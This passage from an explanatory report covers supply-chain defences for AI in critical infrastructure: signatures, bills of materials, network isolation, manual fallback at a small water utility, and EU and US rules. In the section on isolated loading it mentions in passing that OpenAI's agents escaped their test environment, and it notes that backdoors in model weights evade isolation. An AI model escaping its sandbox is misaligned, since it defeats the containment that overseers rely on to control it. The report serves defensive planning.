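Few projects use delays yet. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Only 135 (9%) adopted its delay feature in the first ten months, usually set to seven days. Of 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automated code checker. Warnings and safe default settings may therefore spread the practice faster than written advice. The study did not measure whether the delays stopped any attacks.

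### Signatures and publishing credentials

A digital signature links a file to its publisher. The publisher's software computes a fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the file since. Signatures work well against an attacker who replaces a file on a download site but doesn't have the secret key.

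A valid signature proves who published a file, not that the file is safe. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 had a valid signature because the attackers controlled the project's release system. A careless or dishonest publisher can also sign a harmful file.

Some projects add an attestation, a signed record of how a file was made, including the source code and build machine. If users check it, an attestation can expose a package that an attacker uploaded directly to a registry, as happened to LiteLLM in March. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that attestations work less well for models because the main systems can't represent the ancestry of a model that several organisations helped to make.

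Projects can also replace stored, long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived tokens. The build machine proves its identity to the registry and gets a token that expires within minutes. Such tokens would probably have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM, but they did not stop the October one. Only a project's maintainers can make this change, though operators can favour projects that have made it.

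### Inventories of software and models

A software bill of materials lists a product's components, usually with their versions and suppliers. An AI bill of materials adds the models and, ideally, the data used to train them. CISA and its partners advise operators to request such a list from vendors.

A list of software components can greatly shorten the search for a flawed one, though it doesn't block an attack. With good lists, much of the work of finding Log4j in 2021 would have been a text search.

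Component lists, however, usually miss code that developers copied from another project, such as the flawed messaging code that SGLang took from vLLM. They may show a renamed model only under its new name. They also don't show whether the operator uses the feature that contains a flaw.

Public catalogues of flaws can also be slow. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which flaws took up to 392 days to appear in them. The team also found from developers' discussions that problems with models and data often had no direct fix. An operator that finds a bad model on its list may therefore have to replace it or switch it off.

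### Separation, permissions and isolated loading

Network separation limits where an intruder can go. An operator divides its computers into groups and allows only the connections each group needs. For example, an intruder who has broken into an office laptop cannot reach a vLLM server that accepts messages only from its partner machines.

CISA and its partners prefer that data only flow outward from equipment, and an operator can enforce this with a one-way link, which physically can't carry anything back. Someone who hijacks the AI could then see old pressure readings but couldn't send a command to a pump. They could still mislead staff with false advice, and a one-way link isn't an option for AI that has to control equipment directly.

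Operators should also restrict outgoing connections. insanitybit argues that most services need to contact only a few known addresses. Limiting a server to those addresses would probably have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending out its secrets. Some malware gets around such limits by sending data through routes that many companies allow, such as DNS queries or GitHub.

Narrow permissions limit what an intruder can do. A model that summarises maintenance reports needs permission to read them, but not to delete them or read the payroll. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is good evidence for this measure.

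An operator can limit the damage from a malicious model file by loading it on an isolated machine with no credentials or internet connection. Any hidden commands would still run, but there would be no credentials to steal and no way to send data out. Scanners and data-only formats such as safetensors reduce the danger further. Isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. It also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor is part of the model wherever the operator runs it.

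These mechanisms are well understood, but there is little data on how many AI breaches each one prevents. Most of the evidence comes from incidents that a measure would have stopped, and successful defences rarely make the news.

### Running the service without the AI

When prevention fails, the harm depends on how quickly staff can take the AI out of use and what they can put in its place. CISA and its partners recommend several preparations:

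- Set limits for the AI's performance, and return to conventional automation or manual control if it falls below them.
- Write down how to bypass or replace the AI, and include this in the emergency plan.
- Train staff to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or the sound of a motor.
- Record the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from a person's.
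- Insist on the right to switch off AI features that a vendor has built into a product.

Switching everything off is not always safe. If a waterworks stops its pumps, pressure in the pipes can fall and let contaminated water in. The safe response may therefore be to disconnect the AI and run the pumps on a fixed schedule. A separate device can also enforce hard limits that the AI cannot change, such as a maximum chlorine dose.

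Staff need to practise recovery because plans often contain mistakes that only show up in a drill. For example, they may find that the manual valve has rusted or that the only copy of the instructions is on the server that failed. They also need to test backups and should keep at least one offline, like the copy of Maersk's directory that survived the NotPetya attack.

The agencies' recommendations come from engineering experience, and their guidance contains no trials or failure rates. The best support for them comes from older incidents, such as the manual recovery from the 2015 attack in Ukraine. However, a large grid changes too fast for people to balance it entirely by hand, so its operators need conventional software as the fallback.

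### A water utility with 12 employees

Suppose a water utility serves 20,000 people and has 12 employees, one of whom looks after the computers. It uses an AI forecast to schedule its pumps and a hosted AI assistant to help with letters. The table ranks the defences it could apply by how much protection each gives for the effort involved. The times are rough guesses.

| Rank | Measure | Effort in the first year | Main benefit |
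|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take controllers and AI servers off the internet, and let plant data flow only outwards | 3 working days | An intruder in the office can't reach the pumps |
| 2 | Practise running the plant without AI or remote control | 8 working days across the staff | Water keeps flowing whatever caused the failure |
| 3 | Give the assistant access to a few folders and set a spending limit | Half a day | A stolen key exposes little |
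| 4 | Install confirmed urgent fixes at once and other updates after a week | 1 day, then an hour a week | Fewer known flaws and hijacked releases |
| 5 | Ask vendors for bills of materials and a way to switch off AI features | 2 days | Faster answers when a flaw becomes public |
| 6 | Load downloaded models on an isolated machine | 2 days | A malicious file finds nothing to steal |
| 7 | Test models for backdoors | Several weeks | Very little, since current tools are not designed for forecasting models |

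A hypothetical calculation shows why the first two rank highest. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that an attacker stops the pumps through a network connection and a 3% chance that something else stops them, such as a faulty update or a storm. Either failure lasts four days and costs the community $1 million a day.

Separating the networks cuts the chance of an attack from 2% to 0.5%. That saves $60,000 a year on average, or $2,500 for each of the 24 hours of work. Drills then cut any outage from four days to one. Since the remaining chance of failure is 3.5%, the drills save $105,000 a year, or about $1,600 for each of their 64 hours of work.

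The measures overlap. If the utility had held the drills first, separating the networks would have saved only $15,000, because the attacks it prevents would have done less harm. A utility that already practises manual control should therefore expect smaller savings from the next measure it buys.

The ranking would change for a different operator. A company that builds its own AI software installs far more packages than the water utility, so it should put lock files and delayed updates near the top. The utility gets most of its software from vendors and depends on them to use these defences.

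### What EU law requires of software makers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. It applies in stages, as do the rules for infrastructure in a separate law, the AI Act:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| December 2, 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in infrastructure |
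| December 11, 2027 | Manufacturers meet the main security requirements, and open-source stewards start reporting |

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer that learns of an attack using a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For a severe security incident, the final report is due within a month of the fuller report.

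The reporting duty covers products sold before the law applied. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty continues even after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. But manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems. The duty starts when they become aware of one, so a company that looks less may also report less.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also build products securely, handle flaws throughout a support period and keep a bill of materials, according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*. They are responsible for the whole product, including its free components, which they must check with appropriate care, for instance by looking at their history of security updates. If they find a flaw in a component, they must report it to the maintainers, deal with it and share any fix where appropriate. This could move some repair work from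 volunteers to the companies that profit from their code.

The bills of materials could also help show how far essential services depend on open-source AI. National authorities may request them for certain kinds of product and pool the results anonymously to study which components the EU relies on. The authorities would still need to find out which operators use those products and for what.

### Volunteers and open-source stewards

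The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to people who contribute code to an open-source project that they aren't responsible for. It also generally excludes free software that its makers don't earn money from. Open Source For You reports that the Commission clarified in July 2026 that voluntary donations and sponsorship don't make a project commercial, but selling a paid enterprise edition does. A site that only hosts packages isn't a distributor under the law.

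A foundation or company that provides long-term support for an open-source project can count as a steward if the software is meant for business use. The PyTorch Foundation is probably one. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires them to document a policy for secure development and for handling flaws. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reporting duties start in September 2026 for manufacturers and in December 2027 for stewards.

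Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act appear to start only in December 2027, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform*. It advises checking the July 2025 correction to the law, which changed the exceptions to fines that matter for stewards. Small manufacturers must report too, but TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* notes that they aren't fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

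It is too early to tell whether any of this reduces breaches. Reporting began less than three months ago, and ENISA's first analysis of trends isn't due until 2028.

### The AI Act and the operators

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for AI that it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must enable people to oversee these systems and must protect the systems against threats such as poisoned training data. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that amendments took effect on July 27, 2026. *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new start date for the rules as December 2, 2027.

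The amendments also narrow the meaning of "safety component". Under the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system qualifies only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant only to improve performance or automate work doesn't count. A model that watches for dangerous water pressure would probably be high-risk, while one that schedules pumps to save electricity probably would not. The scheduling model could still cause a shortage if it failed, so the legal category is a poor guide to how much a service depends on a model.

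The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems unless someone puts them on the market or into service as high-risk systems. A volunteer can publish a general forecasting model without meeting the high-risk rules, but a company that turns it into a safety system for waterworks has to meet them, as does a utility that builds such a system for its own use. Developers of open general-purpose models can also skip some documentation, unless the model is capable enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

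Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires many operators in essential sectors to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and to report serious incidents. It generally leaves out small companies, so the utility with 12 employees would probably be exempt unless its government considered it critical.

### Duties in the United States

The United States has no single law like the Cyber Resilience Act, and duties vary by sector. When CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, civilian federal agencies must deal with it by a deadline. The deadline doesn't bind private utilities, and the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology is voluntary for everyone.

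Companies that run the high-voltage electricity grid must meet security standards, including standards for risks from suppliers. Rules for water systems are weaker. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyberattacks, and to prepare an emergency plan. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check the cybersecurity of water systems during inspections, but withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations sued. The utility in the example would have to write a plan, but no federal rule would require it to separate its networks or practise working without AI.

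The US government has also relaxed some demands on software suppliers. A June 2025 executive order cancelled a plan to make federal contractors submit detailed proof of secure development. In January 2026 the White House budget office dropped a government-wide requirement for suppliers to attest to secure practices and left each agency to decide what to ask for.

### Who pays the maintainers?

Most of these laws assume that someone will write the fixes. Much of that work is unpaid, and companies, foundations and governments pay for only part of the rest. The $12.5 million the Linux Foundation announced in March 2026 is one of the larger recent sums. Divided equally among the 11,508 transitive packages in Cesarano and Monperrus' sample, it would come to about $1,090 each, enough to pay an experienced American programmer for a few days.

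Funders therefore have to choose which projects to support. GitHub runs a fund that gives selected projects $10,000 each and security training. The simulation by He and colleagues supports focusing on selected projects, since changes to only 100 npm packages made a noticeable difference across the registry.

Paying to find flaws is not enough without also paying to fix them. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, a public body, paid for a security audit of PHP that found 27 problems, 17 of which affected security. The PHP2Shell flaws were still not fixed until 2026, although a developer had seen signs of them while dealing with audit results.

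Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a company can give money or code to an open-source project without making it commercial, so the volunteers don't take on a manufacturer's duties. The Commission may also set up voluntary security checks for open-source components, which manufacturers, users or governments could pay for. Water utilities, for example, could share the cost of checking a forecasting library that none of them could afford to check alone.
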